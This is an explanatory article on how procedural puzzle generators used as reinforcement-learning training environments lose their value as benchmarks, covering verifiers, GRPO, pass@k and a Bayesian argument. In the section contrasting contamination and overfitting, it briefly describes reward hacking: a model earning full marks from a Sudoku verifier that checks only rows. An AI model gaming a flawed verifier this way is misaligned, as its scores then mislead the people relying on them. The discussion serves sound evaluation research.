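# Loss of evaluation value when procedural puzzle generators become reinforcement-learning training environments

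## Puzzle generators, verifiers and reinforcement learning from checked answers

A procedural puzzle generator is a program that creates new puzzles of one type, such as Sudoku grids or lists of numbers to sort, from random choices and a few settings. A second program, the verifier, checks answers and returns a score. Researchers use these programs to test the reasoning of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because a model cannot have memorized the answer to a puzzle that did not exist until the test began. Developers now also use them to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a puzzle and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model may therefore have been trained extensively on the same program that generates its test questions, which makes it unclear what to conclude from a good score.

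Two terms recur throughout. An instance is one concrete puzzle, and a task family is all the instances that share one set of rules.

### One puzzle from start to finish

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates sorting puzzles. The program starts from a random seed, a number that fixes every later random choice, so the same seed with the same settings reproduces the same puzzle. It also takes a difficulty level, d. The list to be sorted contains roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is three at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about twenty at level 20.

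Suppose that at level 10 the program draws the numbers 41, 7, 93, 18, 60, 2, 75 and 33. It inserts them into a fixed text that asks for the list in ascending order, on a single line, with spaces between the numbers. The finished text is the prompt, and the model sees nothing else. The verifier then reads the model's reply and applies fixed rules:

| Final answer | Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|---|
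| 2 7 18 33 41 60 75 93 | All eight positions correct | 1 |
| 2 7 18 41 33 60 75 93 | Six of eight positions correct | 0.06 |
| 2 7 18 33 41 60 75 | One number missing | −0.5 |
| "The list is already in order" | No list of numbers to read | −1 |

A list of the right length scores (x/N)^10, where N is the length and x is the number of correct positions. If an eight-item list is correct except that two neighbouring items are swapped, it scores only (6/8)^10, or about 0.06.

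### The parts of an environment

In reinforcement learning, an environment is whatever sets a task and returns a reward. Zeng and colleagues define a verifiable environment as a triple, E = (I, P, R), where I is the input template (fixed text with gaps), P is the problem generator, and R is the verifier.

The difficulty level d, a whole number from 0 upwards, selects a version P_d of P. Running P_d yields a set of parameters p, written p ~ P_d. In the sorting task, p consists of the list's length and contents. Filling the template with p gives the prompt I_p, and p also determines the verifier R_p for that instance. The reward for a model's output o is the number R_p(o). The effect of an extra level depends on the task family; it lengthens the list in sorting and adds digits in multiplication.

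Once the generator and verifier are written, no person has to write questions or mark answers. The labour goes into writing these programs, which Zeng and colleagues found hard to delegate to language models. The environments that leading models built for them often had ambiguous templates, unreliable generators or verifiers that handled unexpected replies badly.

### Where the correct answer comes from

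A verifier needs some way to tell right from wrong, and designers have two main ways to supply it.

A generator can choose the answer before building the puzzle. For example, a Sudoku generator can start from a completed grid, shuffle it in ways that preserve the rules (swapping certain rows, exchanging all the 3s for 7s) and then blank out some of the cells. It then has the answer without solving the puzzle. The same method works for calculus problems that ask for an antiderivative, a function with a given derivative. Finding one is often difficult, and for many functions no formula in elementary terms exists. So the generator builds a random function first, differentiates it by routine rules and presents the derivative as the question. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the function in the question.

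A planted answer need not be the only correct one. Blanking many cells of a Sudoku grid may leave several valid completions, so the verifier in this design checks the rows, columns and boxes instead of comparing the reply with the original grid. Planting also restricts the questions a designer can ask. In one task from Zeng and colleagues, the model must find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. Their generator lays down such a route and then adds further connections at random, so every instance has a solution. A test that also included unsolvable networks would need proof that no route exists. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the absence of a route is harder to certify, because a failed search may only mean that the search was too short.

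The other way is to compute the answer with a solver. For a sorting task, the verifier runs an ordinary sorting program and compares its output with the model's, position by position. Many of the tasks in *RLVE* come from programming competitions, where contestants write code to produce an answer. The environment runs a known solution, and the model has to reach the same result without executing any code. A solver can also handle puzzles that have no solution, provided that an exhaustive search is practical. In a maze task in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of generators and verifiers (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), the correct reply is sometimes "infeasible", which a computer can establish almost instantly for a small grid.

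### Why checking can cost less than solving

In Sudoku, the usual example, a solver has to try candidates against many constraints at once, while a checker only has to look for repeated digits. Computer scientists do not know whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This is the P versus NP question. Nobody has found a fast general method for the hardest problems of this type, called NP-complete, which include the route-finding task.

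Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as solving. He adds that preparation can create a gap between the two where there was none, since anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance. Planting an answer in a puzzle is this kind of preparation.

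In practice, much of the verifier's advantage comes from being allowed to run programs when the model is not. A computer solves an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku in well under a second, so at that size the designer could use a solver. The theoretical gap between solving a puzzle and checking a solution matters as the grids grow.

### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, using a verifier's scores. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. One round goes as follows:

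1. The current model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differ. The DeepSeekMath team used 64 per question.
2. The verifier scores each answer, giving rewards R_1 to R_G.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing an advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. An update to the model's internal weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

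In this form of the algorithm, every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. A correct answer reached through a faulty step therefore gets the same reinforcement as one with sound reasoning throughout. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the algorithm limits how much credit a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it may add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

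The DeepSeekMath team took its rewards from a reward model, a second neural network trained to estimate the quality of an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

If two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise states that hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeed can provide a strong training signal.

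If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the update favours no answer over another. The same happens when all eight are wrong, and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt, whether it was one step from the solution or nowhere near it. Developers often discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

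If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that a group of G attempts is usable is 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G. For a puzzle that the model solves 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts are usable, and about 47% of groups of 64. The figures are the same for a puzzle that the model solves 99% of the time. With partial credit, as in the sorting task, a group of wrong answers is still usable if their scores differ.

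This arithmetic makes generators attractive for training models. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on sorting puzzles from a fixed range of easy levels, and the share of usable prompts eventually fell to zero. A fixed collection of questions also runs out of usable prompts, whereas a generator with a difficulty setting can supply longer lists to sort.

### Counting success over several attempts

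Because a model's answers vary between attempts, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If pass@100 is high and pass@1 is low, the model can produce the correct answer but rarely does.

Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones and computing

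pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.948.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured accuracy into 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k underestimates pass@k on average. In the same example the formula gives 0.944, and the difference is small, but the bias matters when evaluators compare models from different numbers of samples.

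### Why generators became tests, and then training material

Most benchmarks for language models, such as the widely used mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, are fixed lists of questions. Once the questions and answers are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then answer correctly from memory. Researchers call this contamination. A score on a contaminated benchmark reflects both ability and memory, and people who cannot inspect the training data have no simple way to separate the two.

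Stojanovski and colleagues write that existing benchmarks are often "quickly memorized", and they argue that procedural generation solves this problem because no two instances are identical. They built their library for this reason, but their experiments do not measure leakage.

The argument also depends on the size of the task family. There are 10^16 possible lists of eight whole numbers below 100, so a random draw will almost certainly be new. But the prime-factorization generator in *Reasoning Gym*, at its default settings, picks a number between 2 and 1,000, so it can produce at most 999 different questions, and a modest training run would cover most of them. For large families, generating new puzzles does protect against recall, because nobody can have published the answer to a puzzle that a program has just made up.

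Fresh instances don't prevent a model from practicing on the same kind of puzzle. An automatic test and RLVR both need a supply of prompts and a program that scores the replies. Wei states as a general rule that the ability to verify solutions "is equivalent to ability to create an RL environment". Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public collection of environments, describes training environments and evaluations of AI agents as "basically the same thing" in its documentation.

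Developers have strong reasons to use puzzle generators for training. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe reinforcement-learning environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

A puzzle library used for testing can be used for training with hardly any extra work. *ReasoningGymEnv*, which connects the *Reasoning Gym* puzzles to the Verifiers training toolkit, produces 1,000 training examples and 100 evaluation examples by default. Both sets come from the same generator with the same settings, and only the seeds differ.

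## Libraries released as both training environments and benchmarks

Since 2025, research groups have released several large libraries of puzzle generators. Most of these libraries use the same programs to generate training and test puzzles. In their abstract, Stojanovski and colleagues describe their library, *Reasoning Gym*, as effective "in both evaluating and reinforcement learning of reasoning models". They also write that its categories let users "target specific abilities during training or evaluation".

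Three more libraries appeared in May 2025. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides generators and verifiers for logic tasks such as Sudoku and ciphers. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) pairs a set of puzzle generators with a benchmark called Enigmata-Eval. *KORGym* (ByteDance's Seed research group and two partners, 2025) is a platform of text and image games, some played over many turns. Two larger collections followed. Zeng and colleagues released *RLVE-Gym*, the environments used in their *RLVE* experiments, in November 2025 and published the work at ICML in 2026. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides environments that generate an image and a question about it.

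| Library | Date | Developers | Task families | Difficulty control | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Gym* | 2025 | Stojanovski and colleagues | Over 100 | Settings for each generator, with easy and hard versions | New draws from the same generators |
| *SynLogic* | May 2025 | Liu and colleagues (MiniMax and two Hong Kong universities) | 35 | Settings for each task, tuned against existing models | 10 validation puzzles per task |
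| *Enigmata* | May 2025 | ByteDance Seed and several Chinese universities | 36 | Easy, medium and hard | Enigmata-Eval, 4,758 fixed puzzles |
| *KORGym* | May 2025 | ByteDance Seed, M-A-P and Beihang University | 51 games | Settings for each game | Seeds 1 to 50 |
| *RLVE-Gym* | November 2025 (ICML 2026) | Zeng and colleagues | 400 | Levels from 0 upwards, with no upper limit | 2,500 problems from 50 environments, for analysis only |
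| *TRON* | June 2026 | Yang and colleagues (University of Georgia) | 520, all visual | Levels 0 to 9 | Ten outside benchmarks |

Other groups have since extended the approach. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) adapts the original library to more languages. *Reasoning Core* (2026) is a collection of generated tasks for supervised training, in which a model learns from finished answers, but its scoring programs can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. SCALER and ReSyn, two projects cited in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), use language models to write the environments and verifiers, which reduces manual work.

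### Difficulty controls and test sets

*Reasoning Gym* lets the user set quantities such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Separate settings change a puzzle's structure or only its wording. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by testing puzzles on existing models. Their upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a puzzle at least once in ten attempts, and their lower limit was the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models had a pass rate between zero and one half. They also made an easier version for training a small model, but removed eight tasks on which the model's accuracy stayed at zero after training.

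Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty during training. Each environment starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the program adds the next level. It drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide. The levels in *TRON* can change the reasoning a puzzle needs as well as its size. In one geometry environment, level 0 asks for the third angle of a triangle, and level 9 requires a four-step deduction involving parallel lines. To check that higher levels were harder, Yang and colleagues ran a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the whole suite. Its average pass rate fell from 72.8% at level 0 to 41.3% at level 9.

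*Enigmata* has the most conventional test set of the six. Enigmata-Eval contains up to 50 puzzles per task at each of three difficulty levels, with "strict train-eval separation" according to the project page. The separation applies to individual puzzles. The training generators cover every task family in the benchmark, so a model trained on the full library has practised all of them.

*KORGym* generates its test games with seeds 1 to 50. Publishing the seeds makes the results reproducible, but a developer who also trains on the platform has to avoid those seeds to keep even the individual test puzzles new to the model.

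Yang and colleagues call *TRON* a training suite "rather than another evaluation taxonomy", and they evaluate their trained models on benchmarks made by others. But the software doesn't prevent people from using the generators as a test, as Yang and colleagues did in their own check with Qwen3-VL-4B.

### What Reasoning Gym measured in early 2025

Stojanovski and colleagues tested leading models on the hard settings of their library, with no worked examples in the prompt. Three models trained specifically for reasoning scored highest, with o3-mini averaging 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Among general-purpose models, Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. Scores were usually lower on the hard settings than on the easy ones. Even the strongest models scored below 50% on games and on the category labeled cognition, where a model has to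 work out spatial patterns from text.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the figures date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ability. They still show how hard such a comparison is to interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues take the 22-point gap between o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick as a sign that RLVR "unlocks qualitatively different capabilities". But the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides reinforcement learning. Some of the reasoning models may also have practised on similar puzzles, in which case part of the gap would reflect familiarity. An outsider could not tell from the scores alone and would need to know what each model had trained on.

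### How RLVE-Gym used up its own test

The *RLVE* experiments show how a library can stop being a test for the models its own developers train. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each to make a fixed test of 2,500 problems. They picked 256 of the remaining 350 environments for training, so no test problem came from a training environment. They then compared models trained on 1, 4, 16 and all 256 environments, and those trained on more environments did better on the test.

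This finding also gives developers a reason to stop reserving environments for evaluation. If every additional environment improves the model, a developer who wants the best model will train on the 50 reserved ones too. Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 environments in their main runs.

One of these runs started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA that had stopped improving on its original training data. About 1,100 hours of computing on H100 chips raised its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised the average by 0.49 points.

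The 2,500 problems were chosen to measure performance on unfamiliar environments, but they could not do this for the final models, which had trained on all of those environments. Zeng and colleagues did not present them as a test of the final models. To restore the original test, someone would have to train a new model with some environments left out.

The same 50 environments can still test a model that has never trained on them. The test's validity therefore depends on each model's training history and cannot be guaranteed for every model. The code is public, so any developer can add all 400 environments to a training run, for the same reason that persuaded Zeng and colleagues.

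### Rebuilding other groups' benchmarks

A training library can also include tests that its developers did not create. Liu and colleagues took some of their tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, two established collections of reasoning problems. They found that nearly all benchmark developers had kept their generating code private, so they wrote their own for 33 of their 35 tasks. For the other two, they used existing data from a logic-grid puzzle benchmark and from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

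They then checked for puzzles that appeared in both the training and test sets, found none, and scored their trained models on both BIG-Bench collections. The models therefore could not have recalled particular answers from training, but they may have practiced the same tasks.

On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the larger SynLogic model scored 25.5%, against 17.5% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size. The smaller one scored 8.0%, above the 3.8% of the model it started from but below the 12.4% of the corresponding general-purpose model. Training on rebuilt tasks evidently did not guarantee a high score. Where scores rose, the overlap in tasks makes it hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

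*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues) reports a score of 32.8% on ARC-AGI, above o1 and the high-effort version of o3-mini at the time. This result needs the same caution because, according to the project page, the training mix also contained ARC-AGI puzzles.

### Which models trained on generated puzzles

The best-documented cases are research models whose developers published the training library along with the results. ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, a larger model, is only partly documented.

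| Model | Puzzle training on record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SynLogic-7B | About 16,000 easier *SynLogic* puzzles | Liu and colleagues |
| SynLogic-32B | About 33,000 harder *SynLogic* puzzles | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Enigmata | *Enigmata* and ARC-AGI puzzles, together with mathematics problems | *Enigmata* |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 and OpenThinker3-1.5B, after further training | All 400 *RLVE-Gym* environments | Zeng and colleagues |
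| Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B, after further training | *TRON* environments from all five of its ability groups | Yang and colleagues |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | About 10,000 puzzles from 22 task families | ByteDance's technical report |

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes writing a generator and a verifier for each of 22 "commonly studied tasks". It says that the generators can produce both "training and evaluation data", and that the difficulty of the training puzzles rose with the model's performance. The report names 24-point (reaching 24 from four given numbers), mazes and Sudoku as examples. Outsiders therefore know that even a new Sudoku puzzle is a familiar type of problem for this model, but they can only guess what most of the other tasks are.

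It is less clear whether the released Seed1.5-Thinking model trained on *Enigmata*. The *Enigmata* page, also from ByteDance Seed, describes an experiment that added the library's puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, and reports better results in mathematics and science. The model's technical report came out about six weeks before the *Enigmata* paper and lists 22 puzzle families, while *Enigmata* has 36. The two sets may well overlap, since the same organisation built both, but this is an inference.

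*KORGym* tested a model that had been trained on some of the same types of puzzle. The benchmark contains Sudoku and a maze game, and the paper credits part of Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro's performance to reinforcement learning on 24-point, mazes and Sudoku. Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro is probably another name for ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, because the paper's account of its training mentions the same algorithms, types of data and example puzzles as the Seed1.5-Thinking report.

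However, the overlap does not neatly explain the scores. *KORGym* highlights the model's 84% in the puzzle category, ahead of o3-mini at 79% and o1 at 65%, but that category consists mostly of word games. Sudoku is in the mathematics and logic category, where the model scored 65%, and the maze game is in the spatial category. The model trailed the two OpenAI models in both categories. *KORGym* concludes that suitable reinforcement learning improves reasoning and makes it more balanced. To support that conclusion, the paper would need to compare versions of the model that differed only in puzzle training, and check the full list of 22 families to rule out practice on word games.

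Disclosure has to cover earlier stages of training too. Zeng and colleagues trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments. NVIDIA's researchers had produced that model by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model from DeepSeek, on roughly 136,000 problems, including logical reasoning. Anyone testing the final model on an unfamiliar puzzle would have to check that puzzle against all of these stages.

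Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service, have no general obligation to list the environments they train on. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score in both the *Reasoning Gym* and *KORGym* comparisons of 2025, but without such a list, outsiders could not tell which of those puzzles were new to it. Anthropic's reported plans to spend heavily on environments suggest that such training is extensive, but outsiders cannot tell from a budget which puzzles a model was trained on.

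### The case for dual release

One advantage of releasing a single library for both training and evaluation is lower cost. ByteDance's researchers started with several hundred thousand science and mathematics problems and kept 100,000. They used models to flag answers that looked wrong, and human experts then checked the flagged questions. Zeng and colleagues cite figures of about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours for building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. In their experiments, their own library, *RLVE-Gym*, improved a small model by about two points more than DeepMath-103K did under the same training setup. They describe *RLVE-Gym* as far cheaper to build, although they wrote all 400 environments by hand.

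A shared library also makes controlled experiments possible. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose which task families it sees and test it on the others. They can also vary the number of families, the difficulty or the training method while keeping the rest fixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), for example, selects 40 *Reasoning Gym* tasks for its experiments and reuses eight of them for supervised training. Outside researchers could not easily repeat such a study or change one part of it if the test were private.

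When training and testing share a verifier, they apply the same definition of a correct answer, so one programming error can affect both. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports several such errors in *Enigmata*. For two task families, light up (placing lamps so that they illuminate a whole grid) and navigation from written directions, the verifier accepted only one stored solution, although other solutions were valid. This would have withheld the reward from some correct answers during training and marked the same answers wrong in a test. The researchers also removed the crossword family because its puzzles contained made-up filler letters.

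Automatic checks can catch some faults before release. Yang and colleagues generated 8,320 sample puzzles from their 520 environments and scored each environment by the lowest of four pass rates. The rates measured how often generation succeeded, the image was usable, the question and answer were present, and the verifier accepted the right answer and rejected a fixed wrong one. They rewrote the 18 environments that fell below the top grade. The verifier check suits puzzles with a single correct answer. It would have missed the fault in *Enigmata*'s light-up verifier, which accepted the stored solution and would have rejected an obviously wrong one.

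Repairing a public benchmark also splits it into versions. The original Enigmata-Eval has 4,758 puzzles. The corrected *Enigmata* in *Population-Based Post-Training* has 161,213 training puzzles and 998 test puzzles across 35 families, while the *Enigmata* test set in *SAT-RL* (2026) has 1,901 puzzles across 36 tasks. Two papers can therefore both report an *Enigmata* score for models tested on different puzzles, possibly under different marking rules.

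## Evaluation value and the argument that training removes it

The evaluation value of a test score is how much it should change our beliefs about a model's abilities beyond the tested puzzles. A model trained on a Sudoku generator may score 95% on new Sudoku puzzles. This result may be accurate, but training can change the score's evaluation value.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let A be the claim that a model has some wider ability, and let s be its score. Then

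odds of A after seeing s = odds of A before × P(s | A) / P(s | not A).

P(s | A) is the probability that a model with the ability would get that score, and P(s | not A) is the probability that a model without it would. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by eight, but even a high score leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the greater the score's evaluation value.

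Both probabilities depend on the model's training, so the same score can be strong evidence about one model and almost none about another. Both also depend on the ability that A stands for.

Evaluation value is close to what psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. The test theorists Messick and Kane likewise ask whether evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that this approach does little to help work out what an ability such as reasoning is. The formula above has the same gap because it takes A as given. An evaluator has to specify what A is, for example by listing the unfamiliar tasks that a model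 with the ability should be able to do.

### The argument

1. A puzzle score matters mainly as evidence of ability beyond that puzzle.
2. It is such evidence because a model without the wider ability would probably score low.
3. Training on the generator lets a model without the wider ability score high.
4. So a high score after that training is weak evidence of the wider ability.

Chollet made an early version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before language models were trained on puzzle generators. He wrote that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill at a task without improving a system's ability to generalize. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the nearest one. With enough entries, such a table could master any video game for which a program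 can generate data, but it could handle almost nothing else.

Chollet applied the point to CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two tests that generated new game levels for each trial. Developers had access to the level generators, so they could train their systems on as many levels as they liked. He recommended that tests of general ability avoid any task for which new data "can be generated at will", a rule that would exclude most of the puzzle libraries released since.

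He also explains why the second premise seems natural. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. Designers of human intelligence tests similarly assume people do not practise for them. Neither assumption is safe for a machine whose developers can generate millions of practice questions.

The argument requires only that a model can reach a high score through practice without acquiring the wider ability. It does not depend on Chollet's belief that the deep-learning systems of 2019 could generalize only to situations much like their training data.

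### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some wider ability, and counts any score above 90% as high. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Chance of a high score with the ability | Chance of a high score without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the ability after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the generator | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
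| After training on the generator | 0.98 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 52% |

Before training, the calculation is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. After training, it is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.9), or 52%, so a high score barely raises the evaluator's estimate above 50%.

The loss depends almost entirely on how much practice helps the models that lack the ability. Their chance of a high score rose from 0.1 to 0.9. If training had helped only the models that already had the ability, that chance would have stayed at 0.1, and a high score would have raised the evaluator's belief that a model has the ability to 91%.

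### How this differs from contamination, overfitting and reward hacking

Three better-known problems can also produce high scores that deserve little trust. Better test puzzles or a corrected verifier would reveal each of these problems, but not that a model had trained on the generator's puzzles.

| Problem | What produces the high score | Likely result on new puzzles with a correct verifier |
|---|---|---|
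| Leaked test items | Memory of particular questions or answers | Score falls |
| Overfitting to a finite training set | Patterns peculiar to the training puzzles | Score falls |
| Reward hacking of a faulty verifier | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Score falls once the verifier is correct |
| Practice on the generator | Real skill at this kind of puzzle | Score stays high |

Experiments can sometimes separate memory from familiarity. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) does this for programming tasks. It tests for memory by checking whether a model's output includes hidden test rules that appear neither in the instructions nor in its tool results. It tests for familiarity by comparing scores on 89 known tasks with scores on modified versions of them. Fresh puzzles from a large task family rule out memory but not familiarity.

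Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the practice behind such familiarity "training on the test task" and say that it is not malpractice. They also found evidence that it can affect scores without memorization. On ARC Challenge (a set of school-level questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage over older ones in the usual test format, but did better than them when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Practice at multiple choice explains this result better than memorization of the questions, which should have given the newer models an advantage in both formats.

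The boundary with leakage is not perfectly sharp. In some cases, *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts training and test samples that merely share a source as contamination, and puzzles from one generator share a source. Drawing training and test puzzles from the same generator is ordinary practice when the claim is about Sudoku, but the shared source becomes a problem when the claim is about reasoning in general.

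Overfitting would show up as a gap between training puzzles and new ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, looked for such a gap by training one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scoring both on the test questions. Their measure is

gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set.

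When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received supervised training on worked solutions, it scored 42.0% on the MATH benchmark, about 35% lower than the 64.2% scored by a copy trained on the test set. With reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the test set and the copy that was not both scored 74.0%. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 52.2% to 75.2%, and training on the test questions gave only 75.6%. So reinforcement learning can produce a large gain with very little overfitting to particular questions. The small gap does not show whether the model also gained a wider ability, since a model that had really learned medicine would also show a small gap.

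Reward hacking is a different problem. If a Sudoku verifier checked only the rows, a model could earn full marks by writing the digits 1 to 9 in order on every line, and its score would not even show that it could solve Sudoku. Correcting the verifier would expose this, whereas a model that had learned to solve puzzles from a sound generator would pass the corrected check.

A benchmark can lose its evaluation value without anyone breaking a rule. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) writes that laboratory teams inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks, though this is an experienced researcher's impression and not a measurement.

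### When the puzzle itself is the goal

One reply to the argument is that the score still measures skill at the task family, which is sometimes what people want. Chollet accepts this, calling task-specific performance a "perfectly appropriate" measure when the task is the system's end goal. For example, a firm that needs delivery routes for networks like those its generator produces can validly test a model on new networks from that generator, even if the model trained on others from it.

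Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the choice of test should depend on the claim. A claim about one fixed distribution of problems needs only new samples from that distribution. A claim about a task under changing conditions needs samples from outside the distribution, and a claim about a whole domain needs tasks that developers have not seen. Only one of the eight domain-wide benchmarks they surveyed had, or planned, suitable held-out tasks.

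They give the example of STeP, a web-browsing agent that led the WebArena benchmark with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address. That was reasonable for automating known tasks, but it made the score misleading for anyone choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites.

For most puzzle tests, though, the first premise holds. Few people need a language model to solve Sudoku, since ordinary programs already can. People care about the score because they hope it reflects reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a good measure of a capability makes it possible, among other things, to predict success on novel, related tasks.

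### Whether the score was good evidence before training

The second premise may fail before any model trains on the generator. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that many benchmarks do not clearly establish that success requires the ability they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity.

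Training removes less evaluation value if models without the ability could already score well. If such models had a 0.6 chance of a high score before training, instead of 0.1, a high score would have raised the evaluator's belief that a model has the ability from 50% to only 57%, and the fall to 52% after training would be small. A claim that training ruined a puzzle test therefore needs some evidence that the test worked beforehand.

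Unfamiliarity can also weaken a test, because a capable model may fail for lack of practice with the format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found this effect on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, where models that scored low at first reached accuracy comparable to human doctors' after brief training on the task. Practice that mainly removes unfamiliarity with the format could make a puzzle test more informative.

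### Whether practice builds the wider ability

The most serious challenge is to the third premise, because training on puzzles might teach methods that work elsewhere, such as checking each step or backtracking from a dead end. Zeng and colleagues reported a gain of about three points on outside benchmarks, which suggests that some transfer occurs.

This possibility affects the calculation in two ways. Suppose first that training on the generator gives the wider ability to half of the models that lacked it, so 75% of all models now have it. If the chances of a high score are the same as before, a high score raises the evaluator's belief that a model has the ability from 75% to 77%. The evaluator is right to be more confident than before, but the confidence comes from separate evidence that this kind of training works, and the score itself adds only two percentage points.

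Alternatively, a generator might be so varied that no model could master it without the wider ability. Models without that ability would still score low after training, so the third premise would be false and a high score would keep its value. The third premise is therefore a factual claim about a particular generator and a particular model, and only experiments can establish it.

Wang and Heckel's main experiment is relevant here, although it used mathematics benchmarks rather than puzzle generators. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. When tested directly, those versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the base model. Wang and Heckel then trained every model in the same two stages. The first stage was reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The second was reinforcement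 learning on the test questions without their answers, in which a model was rewarded when its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared.

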